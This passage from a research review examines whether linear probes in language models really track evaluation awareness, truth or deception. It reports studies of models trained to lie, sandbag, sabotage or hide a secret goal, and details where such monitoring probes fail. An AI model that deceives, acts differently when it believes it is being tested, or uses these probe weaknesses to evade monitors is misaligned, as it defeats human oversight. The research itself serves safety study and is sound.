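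The scores depend on the framings too. Noël's main analysis uses four sizes of Qwen 2.5 and the same 400 test items as the earlier studies. The table shows the scores when the monitored trial is paired with each of three deployment framings. Each score is the distance from an AUROC of 0.5 at the best layer. The last column shows the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the parameter count.

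| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent halfway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across the 36 framing pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative. The smallest model scored highest under 11 pairs, and the largest model scored highest under 14.

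A correlation over four models is fragile, and the one in the last row of the table comes almost entirely from the smallest model. To check whether the trends were noise from the test items, Noël split the items in half and refitted each trend on both halves. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after the Spearman–Brown correction, so each framing pair has a reproducible trend on these four models. Noël then repeated the experiment on six sizes of Qwen3 and four sizes of OLMo 2, a family from the Allen Institute for AI. Positive and negative correlations both appeared again, but 67% were positive in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo 2. In those families, a researcher using only one framing pair would more often than not find that scores rise with model size.

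Noël goes further and attributes Manek's disagreement with Chaudhary and colleagues to the choice of prompt, because both published correlations fall between −0.988 and +0.939. That range covers almost every possible correlation, so this is weak evidence. Both studies also took their contrast pairs unmodified from Nguyen and colleagues, so a difference in those pairs cannot explain the disagreement. They tested different models, as Noël acknowledges, and may have formatted the prompts differently. The experiment shows that the choice of framing can reverse a trend with size, but not that it did so between these two studies.

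### Generalizability theory and the number of prompts

Noël uses generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in 1972, to work out how much of a score is due to the model. The theory applies to measurements that depend on choices such as who marks an exam or which questions are on it. Each kind of choice is called a facet, and the theory is used to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each facet and from their combinations.

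Suppose several teachers mark essays by the same students. A strict teacher lowers every student's marks equally, so the ranking doesn't change. A teacher who dislikes long sentences lowers some students' marks more than others', which changes the ranking. The theory's term for this second effect is an interaction between student and marker. Adding teachers with other tastes will remove it, because their preferences tend to average out, but having the same teacher mark ten more essays per student will not, because the dislike affects those essays too.

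Separating these effects requires a crossed design, in which every teacher marks every student. In Noël's design, every model meets every framing pair and every block of test items. The models take the place of the students, the framing pairs are the teachers and the test items are the essays. The generalizability coefficient estimates how well a ranking of models would hold up with new framings and new items:

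Eρ² = M / (M + F/k + I/n + R/(kn))

Here M is the variance between models, F is the variance of the interaction between model and framing pair, I is the variance of the interaction between model and test items, and R is the remaining variance that affects the ranking. k is the number of framing pairs, and n is the number of item blocks. A coefficient of 1 means the ranking would repeat exactly, and 0.8 is a conventional standard. The formula leaves out any framing effect that raises every model's score equally, because it doesn't change the ranking.

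In the four Qwen 2.5 models, differences between models accounted for 0.8% of all the variance in the scores. With one framing pair and one block of items, the coefficient was 0.018. Noël's figures imply that if M is 1, F is about 47 and I is about 3.5. Adding items shrinks I/n and R/(kn), but with one framing pair F/k stays at 47, so the coefficient cannot exceed 1/48, or about 0.021. Adding framing pairs shrinks F/k, the largest term. With unlimited framing pairs and the four blocks of items in Noël's design, the coefficient would reach 0.541.

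That is still below 0.8, so on these estimates no number of framings would be enough without more test items. Noël's recommendation of about nine framing pairs assumes a spread of 0.102 between the highest and lowest models, as the published scores suggest, but the spread Noël measured after averaging over all framings was only 0.023. In OLMo 2, where the models differed more, the formula gave ten framing pairs without that assumption.

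A low coefficient can also mean that the models are alike, just as bathroom scales that work well for most purposes are unreliable for ranking four people of nearly equal weight. The 0.8% comes from four sizes of one model family, and Noël warns that the magnitudes do not transfer. The models' share of the variance was 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo 2, with coefficients of 0.067 and 0.263. The better-supported finding is that the interaction between model and framing was larger than the variance between models in all three families.

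Like the framings, the scoring procedure involves hidden choices. Noël wrote 12 versions of it that all fit the published descriptions but differ in details such as which layers count and whether to drop tokens that contain only spaces. When Noël added the version as another facet, it accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. At one point in the project, a change in how a file encoded line breaks reversed the sign of a main result.

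### What the test items can distinguish

Even if the directions from different framings agreed, they would still need a test that separates evaluation from its usual surface features. The 400 items do this poorly. Those labelled as evaluation are synthetic multiple-choice questions about the model's situation, and those labelled as deployment are requests from real users. Noël trained a classifier on only the counts of 725 words, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out items. Words such as "choices" and "would" predicted evaluation, and words such as "write" and "me" predicted deployment.

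Nguyen and colleagues had compared their direction with two surface features, length and special characters, and both were weak. The word counts show that surface text contains almost all the information needed to sort these items, though not that the direction relies on those words. The classifier had the advantage of training on labelled items from the test set, while the direction came from separate contrast pairs, so Noël does not present the comparison as fair. The result still shows that a high AUROC on these items is weak evidence of evaluation awareness, since a direction for multiple-choice format would also get one.

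Noël also built control directions from scrambled labels, an approach similar to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. Noël kept every yes-or-no pair but chose at random which member of each pair counted as positive, so the average difference had no consistent relation to the concept. Across four Qwen 2.5 models and two ways of formatting the prompts, these directions reached between 70% and 116% of Manek's published scores.

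Such high scores have two causes. First, the two kinds of test item differ along so many dimensions that even an arbitrary direction picks up part of the difference. Second, taking the best result from dozens of layers, and accepting either ranking order, favours the largest accidental separation. Nguyen and colleagues tested their random direction, which scored 0.517, at only one layer, so it was an easier baseline to beat.

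Manek's released code contains both ways of formatting the prompts but doesn't record which one produced the published scores. For the smallest Qwen model, the published score was 0.211. The scrambled directions averaged 0.148 with one format, about two standard deviations lower, and 0.206 with the other, which is barely lower. Of the four models, one exceeded its control by two standard deviations with the first format and two others did with the second, so none did with both. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score of 0.190 was below the control average with both formats. Noël did not run this check on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model in which Nguyen and colleagues found their direction, so their AUROC of 0.816 has not been compared with this control.

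The reanalysis supported one earlier claim. Chaudhary and colleagues found a correlation of +0.600 between score and size, and it was still +0.561 after Noël subtracted the score that a model would get just from having many layers to choose from. The scrambled-label control would be a harder test, but it requires running all 15 models again. Two of the released score files from the earlier studies also appear to have their layers and items swapped. This is unresolved, and the sign of one study's trend depends on which arrangement its authors intended.

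Manek's claim that the best layer shifts with model size is less well supported. When Noël resampled the test items, the best layer moved across 26% of the network in the median case and 83% in the worst, because several layers score almost equally well. The claim may still be true, but a single best layer per model is too unstable a measure to establish it.

### Separating format from context

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, asked whether probes respond to a test or to the way tests usually look. Devbunova treated context (evaluation or deployment) and format (benchmark or casual) as separate variables and collected prompts for all four combinations:

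- Evaluation in benchmark format: questions from three standard benchmarks, MMLU, ARC and GSM8K.
- Deployment in casual format: opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT.
- Deployment in benchmark format: ShareGPT messages that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.
- Evaluation in casual format: the first line of each dialogue in MuTual, a dataset for testing how well models reason about conversations.

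Devbunova trained the first probe in the usual way, to distinguish benchmark questions from casual user messages using activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Devbunova matched the lengths of the two groups so that the probe could not rely on length. A second probe was trained on all four combinations, with context as the label. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

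| Prompts | Correct label | Probe trained on two groups | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue openings | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages in benchmark format | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe classified 94.5% of the reformatted user messages as evaluation. Rewriting the messages in formal, academic language without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the benchmark layout caused the result, not a more formal tone. Devbunova also found that DeepSeek-V3 had filled in answers to some of the rewritten questions. Removing these raised the percentage from 55–70% to about 94%, which rules out leaked answers as the explanation.

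The probe was not necessarily wrong about the model. A person may reasonably take a multiple-choice question with four options for a test, even if it began as a real user's request. The labels record where a prompt came from. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) objects to such labels because they do not show whether the model recognised a particular prompt as a test. If the model judges by layout, a probe that follows layout may track the model's judgement quite well. The 94.5% shows that the probe does not separate context from format, but it does not show whether the model separates them.

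Devbunova interprets the drop to 7.2% as evidence that a probe can learn context once format no longer predicts the label. But each of the four groups comes from its own source, so the new probe may have learned to recognise the sources. A linear probe can do this by adding up unrelated cues. For example, one component of the activation might respond to the style of published exam questions, another to textbook dialogue, and a third to the phrasing of DeepSeek-V3. Positive weights on the first two and a negative weight on the third would sort most prompts correctly, even though no component represents evaluation. Length could also help, since the dialogue openings are shorter than the user messages and Devbunova did not match their lengths.

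The perfect score on the dialogue openings makes this explanation more plausible. The first line of an everyday conversation contains little that suggests a test, and Devbunova calls this group an approximation. A probe that classifies every such line as evaluation has probably learned what MuTual dialogues look like. Testing on the held-out prompts could not reveal this, because they were a random fifth of the same four groups.

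A better test would use sources that weren't used in training. Devbunova came close to this by applying both probes to 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing model safety. Neither probe classified any of the prompts as evaluation. That could be because the probes learned only to recognize their training sources, or because the model represents harmful requests as genuine, so the result doesn't settle the matter. It would be more decisive to train the probes on some benchmarks and dialogue collections and test them on others of the same kinds.

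### Matched pairs and effects on behaviour

Defenders of these directions can reply that well-matched contrast pairs avoid the problem of sources. The 16 pairs from Hua and colleagues keep the task the same and change only the words that indicate a user or an evaluator. Heidari and colleagues used these pairs to extract a direction in each of six models with 7 billion to 49 billion parameters. They tested whether it separated prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from real user prompts in WildChat. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in every model, and random directions did not separate the prompts in the same way.

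Heidari and colleagues argue that a direction from such pairs is unlikely to depend mainly on surface features of the test data. Matching rules out some confounds, such as topic and the general layout of the task, but it doesn't remove the influence of the announcement itself. Noël also used different framings with identical tasks, and changing the framing still turned the direction by 68 degrees on average. The test prompts are a further weakness because MASK and WildChat differ in topic, style and length, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge.

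Heidari and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects behaviour. They added it to the activations of four models and had another language model rate, from 0 to 3, how much awareness of a test the output showed. Steering towards evaluation raised the average rating by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B, while the results for Qwen3-32B were irregular. There is no obvious reason why a direction for multiple-choice layout would make a model write about being tested. Without steering, though, the direction poorly predicted which prompts led a model to mention a test. The rank correlation between the projection score and the rating stayed below 0.19 in absolute value at every layer, close to what random directions gave.

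According to Donnelly and colleagues, Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects) to Python programs in evaluations and to leave them out in deployment. Steering the model towards deployment reduced the type hints. This is better evidence than a high AUROC because the researchers had trained the model's behaviour to depend on evaluation, and steering with the direction changed that behaviour.

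Donnelly and colleagues extended the idea to a model with a less specific signal. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it classifies a prompt as an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its written reasoning. The symbol labels each prompt independently of its source, but imperfectly, because the model responds mainly to prompts that look like test questions and much less to other signs of a test. The researchers then took the direction from the 16 pairs in the original model and applied it to the trained one.

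Steering along this direction changed how often the symbol appeared in answers to WildChat prompts, from 14.8% without steering to 37.5% with steering towards evaluation and 0.9% with steering towards deployment. The same direction failed as a detector. Its projection score just before the model began its reasoning predicted the symbol on WildChat prompts with an AUROC of 0.477, slightly worse than chance, and the median over four datasets was 0.485. The one high score, 0.931, came from a dataset in which the first word of the prompt already predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. Of the four claims from the first section, the steering claim has good support for this direction and the tracking claim has very little.

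Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* that steering away from evaluation reduced a model's refusals of harmful requests but only weakly reduced its remarks about being tested. Part of the effect on refusals may therefore come from overlap with a representation of refusal. Nguyen and colleagues instructed their model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge. Steering with their direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about being in deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. They suggest that the model did not use the direction for this behaviour.

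Neither Noël nor Devbunova claims that models lack a representation of being evaluated, and their experiments don't show that. There is good evidence that models have the information in some form. Before any special training, Qwen3.5-27B wrote in its reasoning that it seemed to be answering a test question on 44.5% of prompts from one reasoning benchmark. After training, it put § in 99.9% of its answers to a set of factual questions, but in only 0.5% when the system prompt stated that this was not an evaluation. The questions were the same, so the model's activations must have differed between the two conditions. However, an explicit statement is easier to recognise than a realistic test, and the information need not lie along one direction that stays the same from prompt to prompt.

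## Transfer to cases where truth and its stand-ins disagree

Datasets used to extract truth directions usually contain confounds that can stand in for truth. True statements tend to be more familiar than false ones, and the honest answer is usually the one the prompt calls for. Testing a probe on cases where truth and these stand-ins disagree, such as when someone has told the model to lie, can show which of them the probe tracks.

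### Why the training data cannot settle the question

Suppose two labels, A and B, match on every example in a dataset. Training a probe to predict A is then the same computation as training one to predict B, so the weights, training accuracy, held-out accuracy and split stability are all the same. Adding more examples on which A and B match doesn't change this. Only examples on which they differ can show which label the probe predicts.

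On such examples the probe will follow A, B or a mixture, depending largely on which the activations express more strongly. In the worked example from the section on stability, the members of a contrast pair differ by 1 in the concept and by 3 in length. With unlimited data, the mean difference points along (1, 3)/√10. Members of a new pair of the same kind differ along this direction by (1 × 1 + 3 × 3)/√10 = 3.16. If the length difference reverses, they differ by (1 × 1 − 3 × 3)/√10 = −2.53, so the direction ranks the pair backwards. An AUROC far below chance therefore suggests that the direction follows a stand-in that has reversed. The direction may still carry information about the concept.

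Adding reversed pairs, which have the opposite length difference, to the training data helps, but the number needed depends on the method. The mean difference ranks reversed pairs correctly on average only when less than 5/9 (56%) of the training pairs have the original length difference. A linear discriminant, which gives less weight to directions along which the pairs vary a lot, does so as long as that share is below 5/6 (83%).

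### Allies and rivals

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses the term "perfect aliasing" for complete agreement between two labels and studies it in a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and which letter stands for which value changes from trial to trial.

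Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by rewarding truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals until it lied to rivals on every trial. A linear probe for the secret bit, trained only on ally trials, had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer. On ally trials, the true value and the answer prescribed by the game are the same label, so the probe may equally well have learned to detect the prescribed answer. The low AUROC therefore doesn't establish that the model had learned to hide or discard the truth.

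On rival trials the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth. Swapping the labels turns every correctly ranked pair of examples into an incorrectly ranked one, and vice versa. For any probe trained on ally trials, the two AUROCs on rival trials therefore sum to one:

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

A truth probe that scores 0.006 is also a prescribed-answer probe that scores 0.994. This follows from the labels alone, whatever the model.

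When Jayabahu trained a probe on ally and rival trials together, with the true value as the label, its AUROC on the same rival trials was 1.000 in all three training runs. The activations therefore still contained information about the true value. A linear probe could not get this result from the prescribed answer and the user's role alone, because the true value equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum of the two reproduces that pattern.

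The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the mixed probe had about 700 training trials and the ally probe about 350. The extra data could have helped the mixed probe reach 1.000, but having less data is a poor explanation for the ally probe's 0.006, since it would tend to push an AUROC towards 0.5 rather than 0. A bigger practical problem is that the mixed probe needs labelled lies, which nobody has for a model that hasn't yet been caught lying.

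Perfect aliasing does not always produce a reversal. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer every time, whatever the true value. The ally probes for these models scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials, as one would expect of a truth probe. The labels are consistent with both truth and its stand-in, so which one a probe tracks depends on the particular model's activations.

Jayabahu found a related problem, in which training a new probe for each condition made a model's representation of truth appear to reverse in some conditions, although most of the apparent change was in the probes. Llama-3.1-8B received 15 differently worded instructions about how to treat rivals. With a new ally probe for each wording, AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained on one wording and applied unchanged to the other 14, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one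 wording, the new and unchanged probes both classified held-out ally trials perfectly but scored 0.080 and 0.986, respectively, on the same rival trials.

A new probe sometimes works better than an unchanged one. Jayabahu applied mixed probes from the original game to a version in which the model has to work out the bit, for instance by comparing the lengths of two queues. In one model their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000 by layer 24.

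In the first version of the game, the prompt states the bit, so a probe may be reading a copy of the prompt rather than anything the model has computed or believes. The second version addresses this main limit by requiring the model to infer the bit. In Gemma-2-9B, a mixed probe could read the stated bit by layer 4, but the inferred bit stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000. Copying a word from the prompt would not explain that delay. However, no model learned to lie reliably about an inferred bit, so the most striking result, a near-zero score in a model that always lies to rivals, comes only from the first version, where the model could copy the bit from the prompt.

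### Truth and negation

Marks and Tegmark extracted truth directions from true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and false counterparts. They found that these directions transferred across topics and sentence structures, and concluded that sufficiently large language models represent the truth of such statements linearly.

In affirmative statements about which country a city is in, whether the city and country belong together is an obvious stand-in for truth. The two disagree when the statement is negated. "Paris is not in France" names a matching city and country but is false. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested earlier truth classifiers on negated versions of the statements they were trained on, and the classifiers failed.

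Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) gave a geometric explanation in *Truth Is Universal*. In simplified form, the activation for a statement is

h ≈ μ + t·g + t·p·q

Here t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is a general truth direction, while q separates true from false in opposite ways depending on the sentence's polarity, meaning whether it is affirmative or negated. (Neither vector has unit length here.) The difference between true and false is 2(g + q) among affirmative statements and 2(g − q) among negated ones. Whether a direction from the first group works on the second depends on the sign of

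(g + q)·(g − q) = ‖g‖² − ‖q‖²

The direction transfers to negated statements if g is longer than q and ranks them backwards if q is longer. In the worked example, the lengths are 1 and 3. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels q in the mean difference and leaves g.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, describe the method of Bürger and colleagues. The method centres the activations and finds a truth direction by least-squares regression on the true and false labels. It then finds a second direction, for polarity, by logistic regression and trains a small classifier on the two projections. The second projection lets the classifier use a different threshold for negated sentences.

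*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that probes fail on negation because weaker models lack a consistent truth direction, and disputes the idea that the probing method is at fault. Bao and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. In Llama-2-7B, the probes did no better than chance on any topic. They beat chance on four topics in Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B and on all six in the instruction-tuned 70B model. In the more capable models, the choice of probe hardly mattered.

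They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is lenient, and used only one layer per model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) shows that results can depend heavily on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities classified new ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and became high only in the middle layers.

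Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation lies along g and q. At layer 7, q accounted for about 0.38 of it and g for about 0.1. At layer 12, each accounted for about 0.33, and in later layers g dominated. This agrees well with the formula, in which transfer succeeds when g is longer than q and fails when it is shorter. Bao and colleagues chose layers 12 and 13 for the two versions of this model, where the two directions are about equally strong, so some of the failures they report may reflect the choice of layer rather than what the model can represent.

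### Harder statements and different instructions

Negation is one of several ways to test a truth direction on statements unlike its training data. Poulis and colleagues wrote statements that take more steps to check, including arithmetic with one to three operations and counting statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 25, probes trained on simple statements about cities worked on negations and on conjunctions of two facts, but did much worse on counting statements.

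Missing information explains only part of this drop. A probe trained on statements that involve counting across two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city statements, but a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. The model's activations therefore still separate true from false five-city statements, though less clearly and along a different direction. Poulis and colleagues caution that harder statements are also longer, so length may contribute to the poor transfer.

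Transfer from arithmetic to geography worked better. A probe trained on equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simpler statements about cities. These datasets share no subject matter and almost no vocabulary, which rules out many stand-ins for truth. But a probe for how likely a statement is to appear in text could also pass this test, because correct sums and correct geography are both more common than incorrect ones in the text that models learn from.

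Adding an instruction also changes the direction. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after a question such as "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the directions from the two formats were nearly perpendicular in many layers, but directions from differently worded questions were very similar. Wording mattered far more in Noël's evaluation framings, where the wording is what differs within a pair. Poulis and colleagues use the same question for true and false statements, so the direct effect of its wording cancels. With the question added, the arithmetic probe's average AUROC on the simpler statements about cities rose to 1.0. Asking a model to judge correctness may bring its representations of different kinds of truth closer together.

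### Deception probes and harmless falsehoods

A deception probe can pick up on more stand-ins than a truth probe can, because lies usually come with a motive, a role or an instruction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues put the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, then trained a linear probe to predict which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not learn from whether the statement was true. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained this way had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 in scenarios such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety tests. This transfer is impressive because the scenarios have little in common with the training statements in topic or format.

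The training label still records the instruction and not whether the model lied. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the two agree in situations that tempt the model to lie, if the instructions are equally common:

agreement = ½ [(1 − d_h) + d_d]

Here d_h and d_d are the rates at which the model lies when told to be honest and when told to deceive. If d_h is 4% and d_d is 90%, the label for the instruction and the label for whether the model lied agree 93% of the time. A probe that detects only the instruction would then look like a good lie detector.

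Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, tested two of these probes on statements that were false or sounded deceptive but were not meant to fool anyone. One probe came from the instruction pairs and the other from role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. Gupta and colleagues asked the model to be sarcastic, to play a game called "Wrong Answers Only", or to rehearse a scene as an actor whose line is a student's false excuse. On these prompts and a set of counterfactual ones, both probes flagged 87% to 100% of responses as deceptive.

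The probes' false-positive rates were below 36% when the model played an alien new to Earth, and when it paraphrased or translated a deceptive reply. Those replies were lies from role-play scenarios, so deceptive subject matter alone does not trigger the probes. But each score is an average over the whole response, and in the published examples the model adds honest comments about its own paraphrase or translation, which may have lowered the scores. A false-positive rate also depends on the threshold, so a high rate does not show that the probe would rank a sarcastic remark above a real lie.

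The two probes' results differed most on a medieval peasant who sincerely holds false beliefs. The role-play probe flagged 96% of the peasant's responses, and the instruction-pair probe flagged 4%. Gupta and colleagues count all these flags as errors because the peasant isn't trying to deceive anyone, but other researchers would count them as correct detections.

### Personas that believe falsehoods

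von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as its default assistant, even if the persona it is playing would believe it. Their reason is that a false claim can harm a user whatever led the model to make it. They collected 8,916 responses from three models to questions such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged. Each model answered once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 personas, including a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician and a party member from Orwell's *1984*.

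In the original data, every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore made a second version in which both answers follow the same persona prompt. They also wrote three sets of test questions in which truth goes against a likely stand-in:

- Likelihood: earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more probable than the right one.
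- Persona belief: the model plays someone who privately believes a falsehood, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and the correct answer breaks this rule while the wrong answer follows it.

The table gives AUROCs in Llama 3.3 70B for ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. It includes five of the eight earlier probes and the probe that von Klinski and colleagues built.

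| What the probe was trained on | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
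| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Statements plus forced wrong answers (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The instruction-pair probe falls from 0.862 to below chance once both answers follow the same prompt, so much of its earlier accuracy probably came from detecting the prompt. The role-play probe keeps most of its accuracy. The results from the medieval peasant fit this pattern. The role-play probe responds more to falsehood, which is a strength under the definition von Klinski and colleagues use but a weakness under the one Gupta and colleagues use. The right definition depends on whether the monitor is meant to catch false statements or attempts to mislead, and further accuracy figures cannot settle that.

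All the earlier probes in the table fail the compliance test, with scores well below 0.5. They seem to score an answer that breaks an instruction as if it were a lie. One earlier probe outside the table scored 0.956 on this test, but it ranked answers backwards on others and scored 0.000 for persona belief.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on data that included questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, so truth and compliance disagree in a third of the training data. In the worked example, that mix would be enough for a trained classifier such as theirs but not for a mean difference. The new probe's perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising because the researchers chose the training data to separate those stand-ins from truth. Its score of 0.976 on personas is more informative because the training data contained no personas. There are probably other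 stand-ins. In Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

### Is deception one thing?

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues argue in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that there are several kinds of deception and a single probe cannot detect them all. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, the layer 2.7% and the statements 2.5%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

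They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and overt lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The probe from the standard instruction pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative had 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 probes separately for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. That figure is optimistic because they picked the winners using the same test data. Still, the rankings are not just noise, because the probe that came first on one half of a dataset also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

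Natarajan and colleagues take the large effect of the instructions as evidence that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of statements. The same result would follow if each direction picked up the wording of its instructions, as Noël's did. In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to favour the company's reputation over full disclosure, and the standard probe flags its truthful answer to a damaging question as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may react to the truth when the role calls for a lie, which would be another stand-in, similar to both the compliance failures and Jayabahu's prescribed answer.

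A better test of their claim is whether a probe for one kind of deception does best on that kind. On artificial datasets for the 16 kinds, the matching probe ranked in the top three for eight of them and beat the standard probe for twelve. This supports some specialisation, but many probes did well on several kinds, so the probes probably also share a component.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) found a similar mixture in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by comparing lies the model told on instruction with lies it told because a scenario gave it a reason to. At layer 35, the directions for the two settings had a cosine of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 for random directions.

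Probes trained on the spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.999 on the instructed ones, while the best transfer in the other direction reached 0.918. One possible reason, based on the identification argument, is that instructed examples contain an explicit order to lie, which a probe can learn to detect. Spontaneous examples contain no such order, so a probe trained on them has to use something that both settings contain. Luikham similarly suggests that probes trained on spontaneous lies may have relied less on features of the setting because their labels came from a judge of the response rather than from the prompt.

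### Training on many kinds of falsehood

If each dataset has its own stand-ins for truth, training on many datasets should make any one of them less useful. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues did this with 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. They defined their target narrowly, as a statement the model believes is false, and mostly used transcripts in which the context shows what is true.

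Much of the dataset is designed so that wording does not predict truth. An assistant gives an honest or a deceptive answer, the user asks whether it was accurate, and the assistant answers "Yes" or "No". The second answer is a lie if it is "No" after an honest answer or "Yes" after a deceptive one, so neither the word nor the honesty of the first answer predicts the label on its own.

The probes transferred to agents that had secret instructions to sabotage a task. After each action, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the two possible answers. The best AUROCs were 0.987 and 0.980 in two collections of tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the agent's actions. The harmless examples included steps from the same episodes before the sabotage began.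 The agent already had its secret instructions during those steps, so detecting the instructions would not have been enough to distinguish sabotage from harmless steps.

The researchers also tested probes on models trained to have a secret goal and deny it. Two of these models could give the same denial when only one of them was lying, so the text gave no clue. With the models' written reasoning removed, a probe separated the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Since the models differ in their weights, a difference unrelated to lying could have contributed. In a second test, each model denied both its own goal and goals it did not have, which holds the model fixed but changes the goal named in the question. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of eight models. Each test controls for the difference the other allows, so together they are good evidence that the probes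 detect more than surface text.

These results are weaker evidence for a single deception direction, because the probe in the hidden-goal tests is a small transformer that combines many layers and tokens rather than projecting onto one vector. Simpler linear probes came close to the transformer probe in sabotage detection on most of the larger models, but on Kimi K3 they scored 0.89 against its 0.98. On hidden goals, the model's own probabilities for answering "Yes" or "No" did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908. The probe may therefore be reading something close to the answer the model is already likely to give.

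### What successes and failures leave open

Successful transfer rules out stand-ins that are absent or reversed in the new setting, but not those that still accompany the concept. For example, true statements tend to be more likely text than false ones in both arithmetic and geography, and pressure to lie may be present in both instructed deception and insider trading. Testing a direction on a new topic or dataset is therefore less informative than testing it on cases where tracking a specific stand-in would give the opposite result from tracking the concept.

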